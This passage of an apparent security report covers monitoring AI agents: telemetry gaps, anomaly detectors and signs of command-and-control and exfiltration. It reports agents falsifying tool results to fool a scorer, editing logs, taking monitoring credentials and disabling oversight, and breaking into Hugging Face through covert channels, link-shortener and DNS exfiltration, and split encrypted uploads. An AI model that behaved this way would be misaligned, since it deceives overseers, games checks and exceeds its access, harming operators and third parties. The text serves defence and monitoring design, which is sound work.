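OpenTelemetry only partly covers attribution. It requires an agent's identifier only where one applies, and a conversation's identifier only where one is available. The listed fields for a tool call include no agent identifier, so tracing a call to its agent depends on an unbroken chain of parent links. According to Mishra and Sharad, the format can carry a delegation number, but it does not define who may issue one, how it passes to a helper agent, or how to tell an action that had no delegation from one whose delegation record is missing.

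*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes a long run in which an agent reads an outdated item from its memory at step 3, causing a failure at step 18. Spans also omit how fresh the memory was and how it entered the agent's reasoning, so a trace could contain both steps with nothing to connect them. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests for this kind of problem by removing one type of information from a trace at a time, such as identity, decisions or the origin of data, and measuring which questions about a failure someone can still answer. Operators could run the same test on their own logs before an incident, and would probably learn more from it than from checking whether a product supports the standard.

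The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to their own repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) dates to 5 May 2026. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, they were still marked as in development on 21 August, with no official release. Field names may therefore change, and a detection rule that relies on an old name can stop working without any error.

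### False results in the agents' transcripts

Everything so far assumes that the records are true. The best evidence that they may be false comes from the investigation METR and Redwood Research published in August 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full written reasoning, and a copy of the message board's 70,000-odd messages and files.

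At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained clear evidence of falsified tool calls, where the record did not match what had run or what it had returned. One transcript shows a command that should have printed a certain word and then paused, but the recorded result is a different word, returned immediately. The falsifications METR found were all small tests like this and easy to spot. At least a fifth of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer and did not mention deceiving people.

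The 7% is a minimum for these transcripts because METR searched them with an AI classifier that missed several known cases, including falsification by the agent that had founded the main message board. More careful falsification would also be harder to find. However, the figure is weak evidence about OpenAI's agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and most of the transcripts came from a search for those that had used the message board, where tampering methods were circulating.

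Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had restarted, and an unknown share ended too early. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated those and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Without a reliable time for each action, it is difficult to match a transcript with a network log, or one company's evidence with another's.

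The researchers also depended on AI to read the material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could check only part of its work. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. These problems weaken the broader account of what the agents did and why more than they weaken the 96 cases, because a person can verify a plainly wrong result in a transcript.

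### Whether OpenAI's statement fits

OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate tool trajectories, and that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. But METR found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. It seems both can be true only if the graders and monitors receive records other than those transcripts.

The two organisations agree about whether records were altered after they were written. Some agents edited or deleted log files they could access, but the official transcripts did not come from those files, and METR did not see any agent successfully change the transcripts' source between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's sentence is consistent with METR's findings if it refers only to stored logs. But in the 96 transcripts, METR found records that were false from the moment the system wrote them.

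OpenAI may keep another log of tool calls that the agents could not affect, but it does not say which logs it means. METR guessed that a scoring model, had there been one, would have read transcripts like those METR received. The ExploitGym scorer apparently never read transcripts, so the part of OpenAI's statement about graders could be correct for this test simply because transcripts could not have deceived the scorer.

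A monitor that received the same transcripts as METR would also have received the false results. It might still have noticed them, because the agents did not alter their written reasoning and the transcripts showed them preparing to falsify the results. But a chance of detecting false results does not mean the logs were unaffected. METR's claim is specific and includes a count, while OpenAI's is general and covers only the attempts it observed. Until OpenAI says which logs it means, other operators should assume that an agent with enough control of its environment can falsify its own tool results.

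### Comparing independent records

Operators should compare records from independent systems, including at least one whose records the agent cannot change, delete or stop, even with stolen credentials. For the package install, the operator could compare the tool-call log with the package server's download records and with connections recorded at a separate network gateway. If the tool-call log shows a routine install but the gateway recorded a large upload to an unknown address at the same time, someone should investigate, whatever the installer's closing message was.

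METR used a version of this method when it picked 100 messages at random from the copy of the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, which it could not have learned from either source alone.

Logs with different names may still share a machine, an administrator or a password, in which case they are not independent. Agents had administrator rights over Artifactory for part of the incident, so its logs were not a safe check on them during that time. METR's copy of the message board dates from 20 July, by which time agents had gained wide control of the systems that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way, but cannot rule it out. Sending each entry immediately to append-only storage under a different administrator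 would have removed most of that doubt, but would not have helped with a result that was already false when it was recorded.

The monitors also need protection. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described two recent cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so. OpenAI's August plan includes host sensors, common monitoring of identities, networks and cloud controls, and two separate layers of network restrictions. The plan goes in the right direction, provided that different credentials protect the different parts.

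Some mismatches between records will have innocent causes, because clocks drift, systems lose entries and a retry can make one action look like two. Matching records can also describe something harmful, such as an upload that nobody had authorised.

A November post in OpenTelemetry's *Posts in 2026* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. OpenAI plans to use automated probes to regularly test whether its controls work. An operator could do this with little effort by having a separate system install a harmless package at known times and checking that the expected entries arrive in each layer. If a test install runs at 03:00 and the host record has no entry for it, staff should treat the period since the last successful test as unmonitored, even if no alarm went off.

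## Learning normal tool use and flagging departures from it

With reliable records, an operator can build the baseline that anomaly detection needs. Such detection is still new for AI agents. Hossain and colleagues found no paper from 2023 to 2025 that directly addressed anomaly detection at the level of an agent's execution, and most tested designs date from 2026.

### Building a baseline

A company that wants a baseline for the coding agent that maintains its online shop would first collect a few months of runs, then remove duplicates and runs that failed for technical reasons. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, kept only the latest run for each attempt at a task by each model, and preferred runs without infrastructure errors. Even then, the rarest pairs of consecutive tool calls often came from seldom-used tools or from failures that produced malformed log entries. A detector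 that looks for rare pairs will also flag those entries unless someone removes them.

The company then chooses features, which are the properties of a run that the detector will compare.

| Feature | Normal for the shop's agent | A departure |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool | Reads files, edits code, runs tests | Sends an email |
| Order | Edits a file, then runs the tests | Submits a change without testing it |
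| Arguments | File paths inside the shop's project | A path in an employee's private folder |
| Timing | A few seconds between calls | Hundreds of calls within a minute |
| Resources touched | Package server and code repository | Payroll database |

Adding features makes the description of normal tool use more precise but also requires more data. An agent with 50 tools has 2,500 possible pairs of consecutive calls and 125,000 possible sequences of three. Even several months of runs would contain only some of these, and many of the missing ones would be harmless.

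Next, the company fits a model by using the collected runs to estimate how likely each behaviour is. The simplest choice is a first-order Markov model, which assumes that the next step depends only on the current one, so the company only needs to count how often each step follows each other step. The company can then score new runs against the model and choose a score above which the monitor raises an alarm.

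### A worked example with surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a step was, given the step before it:

surprisal = −log₂ P(next step | current step)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the step was half as likely. Suppose the shop's records contain 10,000 occasions on which the agent had just read the settings file. The agent ran the tests next on 3,000 of them, a probability of 0.30, which gives 1.7 bits. It contacted an address outside the company next on five of them, a probability of 0.0005 (about the chance of eleven heads in a row from a fair coin), which gives 11.0 bits.

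A step that had never followed the settings file would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. A common fix is to add one to every count. With 10,000 recorded occasions and 50 possible next steps, an unseen step then has a probability of 1 in 10,050 and scores 13.3 bits. With only 100 recorded occasions, the probability would be 1 in 150 and the score 7.2 bits. A new step can therefore look less suspicious under a baseline built from few records than a rare but familiar step does under one built from many.

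The company also needs a way to score whole runs. Adding up the surprisals penalises long runs, and averaging them hides a single rare step. One step of 11 bits among 99 steps of 1.7 bits raises the average only from 1.7 to about 1.8 bits. Using the highest surprisal in the run keeps that step visible, although a longer run has more chances to contain a rare step.

How unusual a score of 11 bits is also depends on the agent. If another agent had 200 rarely used tools and called each with a probability of 0.0005, those calls would together make up 10% of its normal steps, and a score of 11 bits would be routine. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, propose measuring how often normal activity produces a surprisal at least as high as the one observed.

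Estimating such frequencies takes a lot of data. As a rough guide, Hyndman and Frazier suggest having enough data to expect at least ten observations beyond the threshold, which still leaves a typical error of about 30%. A threshold that flags one in 1,000 normal steps would therefore need 10,000 scored steps, and a threshold that flags one in 100,000 would need a million. An operator would probably need more, because the calculation assumes independent observations and the steps of a run depend on one another. For smaller samples, Hyndman and Frazier suggest fitting a curve to the largest scores, but this does not work for all discrete data, so it may not work for tool calls, which are discrete.

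### Honest work with the same score

Suppose the shop changes its payment provider, and a developer asks the agent to check the new connection. The agent reads the settings file and contacts the provider's address. This step scores 11.0 bits, the same as if a hijacked agent were sending the database password to a stranger. Adding the destination as a feature would not help, because both addresses are new. Someone has to check what the developer asked for and what the agent sent to tell the two cases apart.

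Good practice can also be unusual. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reports that a deployed agent followed an execution step with a verification step only 2.1% of the time. Verification would therefore score 5.6 bits of surprisal, and an agent that began verifying its work more often would look more anomalous. The same system had a rule for stopping long runs, but its operators disabled the rule after finding that 97.4% of tasks with more than 15 steps succeeded.

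*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested whether departures from a learned pattern predict failure. One measure was the share of a run's steps that the learned pattern would reject. Its performance was scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The measure scored 0.563 on one set of software tasks and 0.406 on another, where successful runs tended to have a larger share of unfamiliar steps than failed ones. Combining it with measures such as repeated loops, run length and how the run ended raised the scores to 0.747 and 0.653, which is useful for finding runs in trouble but far from reliable.

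### Detectors that learn from normal runs

A more detailed baseline can include which steps belong together and under what conditions. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built one from tool-call logs collected at a network gateway. One of their test agents, which works for a clinic, takes a patient's symptoms, looks up the matching keywords, asks which department to recommend and fetches that department's checklist.

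TraceAegis sorts tools into levels by where they appear in normal runs. Looking up symptoms comes before choosing a department, while the checklists for orthopaedics and psychiatry are on the same level because the agent may fetch them in either order. It uses these levels to split runs into short units, and a language model summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain goes with orthopaedics. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether its units have appeared before, then has a language model check whether the run meets the conditions for those units.

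The researchers tested this on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, produced by requests outside the agent's purpose or by hostile tool responses. The other half had familiar sequences that made no sense, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of abnormal runs that a detector catches, and a perfect score is 1. The best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent.

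In the purchasing tests, TraceAegis's check on order caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of five language models. Its check on meaning caught only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar sequences that made no sense, depending on the model.

In an exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 altered sequences from an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues call this 94.3% accuracy, but all 140 sequences were abnormal, so the figure is recall and does not measure false alarms. They do not report speed. All three agents followed a largely fixed workflow, which suits the method. A coding agent that chooses its own steps for each repair would produce far fewer repeated units.

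*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a neural network called a recurrent autoencoder on 5,752 normal runs instead of extracting explicit conditions. The network reads a run one step at a time, compresses it into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the original steps from them. A poor reconstruction suggests a badly formed sequence. A second part of the network checks whether the steps suit the task. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* wrongly describes this design as rule-based, although it contains no hand-written rules.

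Advani created test anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into normal runs, such as closing a music app in the middle of a search for songs. The detector reached F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two datasets. Simpler methods that averaged all the steps of a run scored no higher than 0.69, because averaging dilutes a bad step, as it does with surprisal. Adding the comparison with the task to reconstruction raised the score on a validation set from 0.75 to 0.92.

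Trajectory Guard checks a run in 32 milliseconds on a GPU and 161 on a CPU, fast enough to check a plan before an agent carries it out. The language models that Advani used as judges took between 557 and 892 milliseconds. But Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more, which Advani attributes to compressing every run into 128 numbers, whatever its length. A run lasting several days could have thousands of steps. The detector caught 86% of the attacks in one outside dataset and 92% of the failures in another, but neither dataset contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

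### Detectors that learn from bad runs

An operator that has examples of bad runs can train a detector to separate them from good ones. The detector then learns what is wrong as well as what is normal, so it is no longer strictly a baseline.

*TrajAD* does this for faulty work. It took successful runs from 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming and web browsing, and changed one step in each, usually in the middle. The change might give the agent a false belief, add a pointless detour, or tell it that the task was complete and have it carry on anyway. A language model then wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the error. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original and labelled with the step where the fault began. People who reviewed 500 examples agreed with the labelled step 94.5% of the time.

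The researchers used this data to train a small language model with four billion parameters. It reached an F1 score of 0.82, averaged over normal and faulty runs, compared with 0.70 for the best model without this training. The gain was larger for locating the fault. The trained model identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description in 54% of cases, while no model without this training exceeded 9%. The paper does not report the model's speed.

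The researchers also trained a version without tasks from simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. It detected faults almost as well as a version trained on those tasks (0.83 against 0.84) but located them less often (38% against 53%). This suggests that some of what it learned applies to unfamiliar work. But the same procedure inserted the faults in all the tasks, so the detector may have partly learned how a language model writes a deliberate mistake. The test included no attackers or naturally occurring faults.

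*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* uses labelled attacks. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which someone altered tool inputs, tool responses, or both. The detector converts the text of each call and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier labels the whole session.

The main finding is that detection depends heavily on the text. A neural network given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for each call's arguments reached an AUROC of 0.64. With text embeddings, the same type of network reached 0.917, and XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975. XGBoost caught 93% of attacked sessions and flagged 7% of normal ones. These figures come from tasks that the detector had not seen in training, since testing on familiar tasks inflated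 the scores. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

The weakest result was for attacks that changed only a tool's input, such as by replacing one file path with another. A neural network using embeddings detected 37% of these cases, compared with 87% when both input and response had changed. The 37% figure is uncertain because there were only 57 input-only cases. A plausible explanation for the low rate is that two file paths can have very similar embeddings even if one leads to a public document and the other to a list of passwords.

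The detector works only after a session has ended, so it can help investigate an attack but not stop one. The paper gives no measured speed for it. The normal sessions came from eight language models and all the attacked ones from a single model, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's writing. A check ruled this out for tool names and similar details but not for the text, which carries most of the signal.

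### Mistakes and attacks

These detectors all look for "anomalies" or "attacks", but the bad runs in their tests differ in kind.

| Detector | Mistakes in the test | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues | Wrong departments or purchasing divisions | Hostile tool responses and forbidden requests |
| Trajectory Guard, by Advani | 836 runs with inserted errors and 184 failures of agent teams | 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval |
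| *TrajAD* | All the bad runs | None |
| Detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* | None by design | All the bad runs |

A detector cannot always distinguish a malfunction from an attack. If a clinic's tool recommends psychiatry for back pain, the tool may be broken or someone may have tampered with it, and the agent would take the same steps in both cases. The detector can still be useful, since someone should inspect the tool either way.

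A detector of mistakes can miss an attack that causes none. For example, a hijacked agent might finish its assigned task correctly and also copy a customer list. The detector may also alert the security team to an agent that tries the same broken command thirty times, when the agent only needs a developer's help.

*OpenClawBench* (2026) records whether a run passed its task separately from whether its steps contain signs of risk, so a run can pass with a high risk score or fail with a low one. The benchmark uses the score only to select runs for closer review and bases the final judgement on the evidence in the steps. An operator could similarly send failed runs to developers and risky runs to security staff, whether or not the risky runs succeeded.

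### Changes in tasks, tools and models

A payroll program does much the same thing every month, but a general-purpose agent may repair a website in the morning and plan a conference in the afternoon. A single baseline for both tasks has to be so broad that harmful actions can fit within it. Separate baselines are narrower, but each is learned from less data.

Another option is to compare each step with the rest of its own run. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every step a score based on surprisal and reconstruction error, then subtracts the run's average and divides by its standard deviation, which adjusts for tasks that are unusual throughout. It also gives extra weight to a step that scores much higher than the one that triggered it. But the method is meant to find the fault in a run that has already failed, and every run has a highest-scoring step even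 if nothing is wrong. It would also work poorly on an agent that misbehaved from the beginning, because the run would contain no normal steps for comparison.

New tools may disrupt detectors more than new tasks do. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, new tasks that used familiar tools made no measurable difference to several detectors, but hiding the tools' identity did. One detector that reads the sequence of tool calls flagged 4.5% of harmless runs when every tool was familiar and 73.7% when none was. Hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%. The runs were synthetic, but the remedy takes little effort and is worth trying.

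Updating the model can shift the baseline even if the tasks and tools stay the same. *AutoSpec* (2026) had several AI models write software with formal proofs and sorted their tool calls into five phases. With Claude Opus 4.5, 18.6% of calls fell in a phase dominated by external tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. With Opus 5.5, that share was 2.8%, while the share in the main writing phase rose from 15.5% to 26.8%. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, however, no phase's share changed by more than four percentage points. An operator therefore can't assume that an update will change the baseline or leave it intact.

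*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) found that most patterns in how coding agents move from one action to the next were very similar across language models. For instance, most models ran their code before submitting it, but they differed in what they did after a search. A baseline might include the shared patterns for all models, while the rest are re-estimated for each one.

Behaviour can also change without a new model. *EATS* (2026) gave a medical agent information about how reliable its tools were in each case. After asking its image-analysis tool a question, the agent then switched to a classification tool less often (0.16 instead of 0.29) and asked the image-analysis tool another question more often (0.18 instead of 0.05). The old baseline would give that second question a score of 4.3 bits, although the agent now has a good reason to ask it.

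*AI Assurance* (2026) warns that companies don't always publish a list of changes when they update the models they host, and that operators who monitor only errors and response times will not see the difference. A drift detector can help by checking whether recent activity still matches the baseline. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), researchers updated the software behind a parking service, and processor use went from steady to erratic. About ten minutes later, three drift detectors had all flagged the change. The detectors could show that the old baseline no longer fitted, but the researchers knew the cause only because they had installed the update.

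Recording the model version with every run makes such changes easier to explain. An update is a likely cause if all the agents using one model change within the same hour, but not if only one does. A poisoned document that all the agents read could also make them change together.

### Misconduct in the baseline

Misconduct in the collected runs becomes part of the baseline. A baseline fitted in June 2026 to the traffic on OpenAI's package server would have included the agents' use of their message board as normal activity. If writing notes made up 5% of the steps after a login, each note would have scored only 4.3 bits. The detector would then have been more likely to flag an agent that stopped using the board than one that joined it.

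Careful selection reduces this risk but takes work. *TrajAD* used a language model to screen 37,625 runs from a collection of expert demonstrations. The model rejected 3,189 of them, about one in twelve, mainly because the reasoning was incoherent. Some of those rejections may have been wrong. But a company's everyday logs are likely to contain more faults than expert demonstrations, and a check for sound reasoning may not remove a competent attack.

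A harmful run in the training data affects some detectors more than others. In a Markov model, one such run among thousands barely changes the probabilities. TraceAegis is more vulnerable because new data can add relationships between tools but never remove existing ones, so it will accept the order of steps in the harmful run until someone rebuilds the model.

Another problem with baselines that update themselves is that they can miss gradual change. For example, a monitor might flag an agent's uploads only when they are more than 20% above the previous week's. It would not flag uploads that grow by 10% a week, even though they would be about 140 times as large after a year.

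*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated an agent that gradually moved from low-risk tools to riskier ones, all of which it was allowed to use. One detector compared the agent's recent steps with the agent's history. Its anomaly score peaked at 0.388 about 210 steps after the change began, then fell to 0.270 over the next 38 steps as the new behaviour became part of that history. A second detector used a frozen record of the first 50 steps, and its score was still rising when the simulation ended.

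This result is weaker evidence of a clear advantage for the frozen record than Fernandez suggests. The self-updating detector still ended with the higher score, 0.270 against 0.217, although the scores are hard to compare because they use different formulas. The result also comes from one simulated sequence. The underlying problem is real, but the simulation gives little indication of how quickly it would appear with a working agent.

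A frozen baseline has the opposite weakness. It would keep flagging the shop's new payment provider long after everyone had approved the change. A sensible compromise is to keep both a frozen baseline, built from runs that people have reviewed, and a current one that updates itself. When the two diverge, someone should find out why before the newer one becomes the standard, by reading some of the runs behind the change instead of relying on the scores.

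## Recognising command-and-control traffic and data exfiltration

An outsider sending instructions to an agent's machine or receiving data from it matters more than most departures from a baseline. Security teams have long looked for both in network and process records. Agents make both harder to detect because they spend most of their time fetching text from elsewhere, acting on it and sending text back.

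### Signs of a control channel

Firewalls usually block unexpected incoming connections, so a malicious program normally has to connect outwards to collect instructions and return results. Defenders look for traces of each part of that cycle.

An intruder may issue a new instruction at any time, so the program under their control checks for one at intervals. A simple measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between connections divided by the average gap. A program that connects every 600 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, has a value of 0.01. Connections that happen independently and at random have a value of about 1, and a person's browsing, with its bursts of clicks and long breaks, usually has a higher one. But a lot of harmless software also connects on a strict schedule, such as a mail program that checks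 for new messages every five minutes.

Destinations can be more informative. A company can count how many of its machines contacted each address in the past month, then look closely at any address that only one machine contacted.

Knowing which program opened the connection also helps. A service that reads uploaded files, for instance, normally does not need to start a command shell or a download tool. The security vendor Elastic matched its detection rules to the public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion and recommends watching for four outcomes, including this kind of unexpected process.

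The last sign is a sequence in which a process receives a little data, a new program starts within a second, and data goes back to the same address. One such sequence is weak evidence, but fifty in an hour are hard to explain by chance. Finding them requires both host and network records, with closely synchronised clocks.

None of these signs depends on reading the traffic. That is a large advantage, because most traffic is encrypted.

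### Why a working agent resembles an infected machine

The coding agent that maintains the online shop sends its conversation so far to a model provider. The provider's reply contains a tool call, which the agent's software runs before sending back the result. On the network, this is the same cycle as command and control, in which the machine fetches an instruction from outside, carries it out and returns the output. All four signs therefore have ordinary causes in an agent.

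| Sign | Ordinary cause | A fact that helps to separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Regular check-ins | The agent asks a build server every 30 seconds whether a long test has finished | Whether the check-ins stop when the test does |
| New destination | The agent reads the manual of a library it has never used | Whether the task gives a reason for the visit, and how much the agent sent |
| Unexpected process opens a connection | A script that the agent wrote a minute ago downloads test data | Which tool call started the script |
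| Commands follow inbound data | Every reply from the model provider | Whether the tool-call log contains the same command |

The comparison in the last row is probably the most useful. If a command ran on the machine and the log has no matching tool call, a hidden program may have issued it. But a command with a matching tool call can still be harmful. Prompt injection, for example, needs no separate control channel, so the monitor has to examine what the agent read.

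Where people use AI tools, connections to model providers are too common to serve as an alarm. Elastic has a rule that detects them, but recommends using it to learn what legitimate traffic looks like and to add context to other alerts. Elastic gives more weight to an AI tool contacting an unusual address, especially after encoding data or splitting it into pieces.

Timing may reveal that an agent is at work. *The Great Escape*, Fetterman's (2026) analysis for the security group Cisco Talos, describes a pattern of pauses while a model reasons and bursts when it acts. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises watching for machine accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless human.

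Elastic reports further clues from Hugging Face's responders. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left the names of test tasks in their searches.

These clues help to identify an agent, but the shop's own coding agent would show most of them too. A burst-and-pause rhythm would be routine on a developer's laptop but a good reason to investigate on a payroll server where no agent should be running. Elastic therefore recommends using the responders' clues to sort and interpret alerts, and advises against blocking activity based on them alone.

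### Control through ordinary services at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need their own server to control the machines they had taken over. According to OpenAI, on 11 July an agent installed a small control program on servers that process users' datasets. Every five seconds, the program fetched a file of commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, ran any new ones and uploaded the output to the same dataset, where the agents collected it without contacting the servers directly. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Schneier, adds that some output also came back through the company's API.

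noze describes a wider set of channels. The main one was a public service that captures web requests so that developers can inspect them, and the agents used more than a hundred single-use addresses on it. They stored programs on text-sharing and file-sharing sites, and when something blocked their direct outgoing traffic they sent it through a relay application hosted at Hugging Face. noze and OpenAI emphasise different channels, probably because they describe different stages. noze dates the construction of the channel to 9 July, two days before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems.

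A blocklist would have done little against this. The addresses belonged to well-regarded services, so, as noze points out, they would not trigger alarms based on domain reputation. Blocking one single-use address would have left the others working. The agents also switched channels when they found one blocked, according to a passage of the timeline reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face could hardly have blocked its own site, since its servers exist to read datasets from it.

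Several other signs remained visible. A check every five seconds produces 720 requests an hour from each server. A server that reads datasets all day might make far more requests in total, but it would seldom need to request the same small file that often. The control program also had to start command shells, which a data-processing service seldom does, and each new command came just after a fetch and just before an upload. If the production servers contacted the request-capturing service directly, that destination would have been unusual for them, even if the service had a good reputation.

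Some of this probably registered at the time, because noze lists runtime analysis among the security layers that produced signals, though it does not identify the individual alerts. Elastic's list of matching rules is weaker evidence that a monitor would have caught the channel, because Elastic sells the rules, chose them after reading the public accounts and replayed the intrusion with mock data. It also states that it does not claim complete coverage.

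Reading the traffic would have helped only partly. The agents compressed and encoded what they sent, and noze describes a plain scan of the logs that recovered 25% of the secrets. Investigators found four times as many after reproducing the key. A scanner that searches outgoing traffic for passwords would probably have had the same difficulty during the attack.

### Data inside web addresses

An agent that can only load web pages can still send out data, because each request includes an address and an address can contain text. The Hugging Face intrusion therefore gives a reason to doubt the distinction made by many monitors, which treat uploads as more dangerous than downloads. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation of public evidence from September 2026, reports that the agents could at first only load web pages, not fill in forms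 or send files. They created almost a million links, mainly through a link-shortening site. Many of the links held a fragment of a program or of data and the location of the next fragment.

The investigators decoded more than 80,000 complete items from these chains, and some of the items contained Hugging Face credentials. They also report that agents moved data out through DNS requests, the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address.

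A monitor that counted only uploaded files would have detected none of this. The number and length of the requests would have been better measures. A million new links spread evenly over 8 to 13 July would be about two every second. Early on, the agents reached the internet through OpenAI's package server, so that server's records may have shown heavy traffic to a link shortener, which has nothing to do with installing packages.

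Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list of links until the investigators reported it on 21 September. By then the links had been public for over two months. Hugging Face said the contents duplicated material it already had, and it had revoked the credentials in July, which limited the practical harm. However, someone else could have found the links before the credentials stopped working, and Hugging Face could not tell from its network records who had read a page on another company's site.

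The evidence survived because the agents had to improvise with public services. Fetterman warns that deliberate attackers largely replace such services with purpose-built infrastructure, which removes some of the traces. This may also help defenders, because a new server has no legitimate visitors, so a connection to it stands out as a rare destination, unlike a connection to a popular site.

### The SesameOp backdoor

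Microsoft (2025) describes SesameOp, a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access) that used an AI company's service as a hidden control channel. Microsoft's incident response team discovered it in July 2025. The intruders had been in the victim's network for several months, and Microsoft concluded that they wanted long-term access for espionage.

The SesameOp backdoor communicated with the intruders through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants. The intruders left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The backdoor collected them, ran them on the infected machine and posted the compressed and encrypted results back to the account. It did not use a language model. The intruders used the API's normal functions for storing and retrieving messages and did not exploit a flaw in OpenAI's service.

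Regular timing would have been an unreliable sign, because the intruders could remotely change how long the backdoor waited between checks. The destination was also unhelpful, because a network record would show an encrypted connection to OpenAI, and by 2025 many companies had programs that made such connections all day.

Microsoft found the SesameOp backdoor while responding to a wider intrusion in which several developer tools had loaded malicious code. Its investigators searched the machines for other tools that had loaded unusual components, and the backdoor was among the files they found. Microsoft does not report that any network alarm led to the discovery.

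The company published a search that other organisations can run on their own records. It lists each program that has contacted OpenAI's API, with the number of devices and days involved. An accounting program on the list would deserve a closer look. A developer tool would be less suspicious, because many now have AI features. SesameOp ran inside a legitimate program, so it would appear under that program's name.

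Companies could make the search more useful by sending all their approved AI traffic through one gateway. A program that contacted the provider directly would then be breaking a rule, whatever its name. The gateway could also check whose account a program sending traffic through it was using, which an ordinary network record does not show.

OpenAI had evidence that the victim lacked. Its review of the account found only limited API calls and no use of its models. An account that stores and deletes messages for months without using a model is odd, although some developers' abandoned tests might look similar. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled the account and its API key. OpenAI had also scheduled the Assistants API for retirement in August 2026, but any service that lets one party store text and another retrieve it could be used the same way.

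### One upload, two explanations

The most common check for exfiltration compares the amount of data leaving a system with the usual amount. Suppose the server that runs the shop's agents uploads an average of 2 MB an hour, with a standard deviation of 1 MB. One night it uploads 16 MB in an hour. The distance from the average, in standard deviations, is

(16 − 2) / 1 = 14.

Hourly uploads tend to be small most of the time and occasionally very large, so a bell curve describes them poorly. If they did follow a bell curve, a value this high would occur about once in 10⁴⁴ hours, but an approved weekly backup of 16 MB is also 14 standard deviations above the mean.

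Including the backups in the baseline does not solve the problem. With one 16 MB hour in every 168, the average rises to about 2.1 MB and the standard deviation to about 1.5 MB. The backup and a theft of the same size are both still 9.5 standard deviations above the average, so the operator needs other facts to tell them apart.

| Fact | Approved backup | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| What started the upload | A scheduled job that an administrator approved | A tool call in the middle of a repair to the date code |
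| Just before the upload | The previous job in the schedule finished | The agent read a web page from outside the company |
| Contents | The same tables as last week | The customer table, which the repair did not require |
| Destination | A storage account that the company owns | A storage account that nobody at the company recognises |
| Preparation | The job compressed and encrypted the data | The agent compressed and encrypted the data |
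| Receipt | The backup system logged a file of the same size | No company system logged the file |

How the data was prepared does not help distinguish theft from a legitimate upload here, even though encryption before an upload often appears on lists of warning signs. The destination helps most, provided that the record includes the name of the storage account. The company and the thief may rent storage from the same provider, and their uploads would then go to the same web domain and differ only in the account name. Even an upload to a familiar account could be theft, because a thief with the right password could collect the data from it later.

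OpenAI reports that one agent workload in the Hugging Face intrusion downloaded a private archive of test material, also 16 MB, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. Five equal parts would be 3.2 MB each. On the shop's server, adding one such part to a normal hour's traffic would put that hour 3.2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 14. Alarms that add up small amounts over many hours or sessions can partly offset this drop.

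This archive also moved from one place on Hugging Face's platform to another. The move changed who could read it, so the most direct evidence would have been private material appearing in a public dataset.

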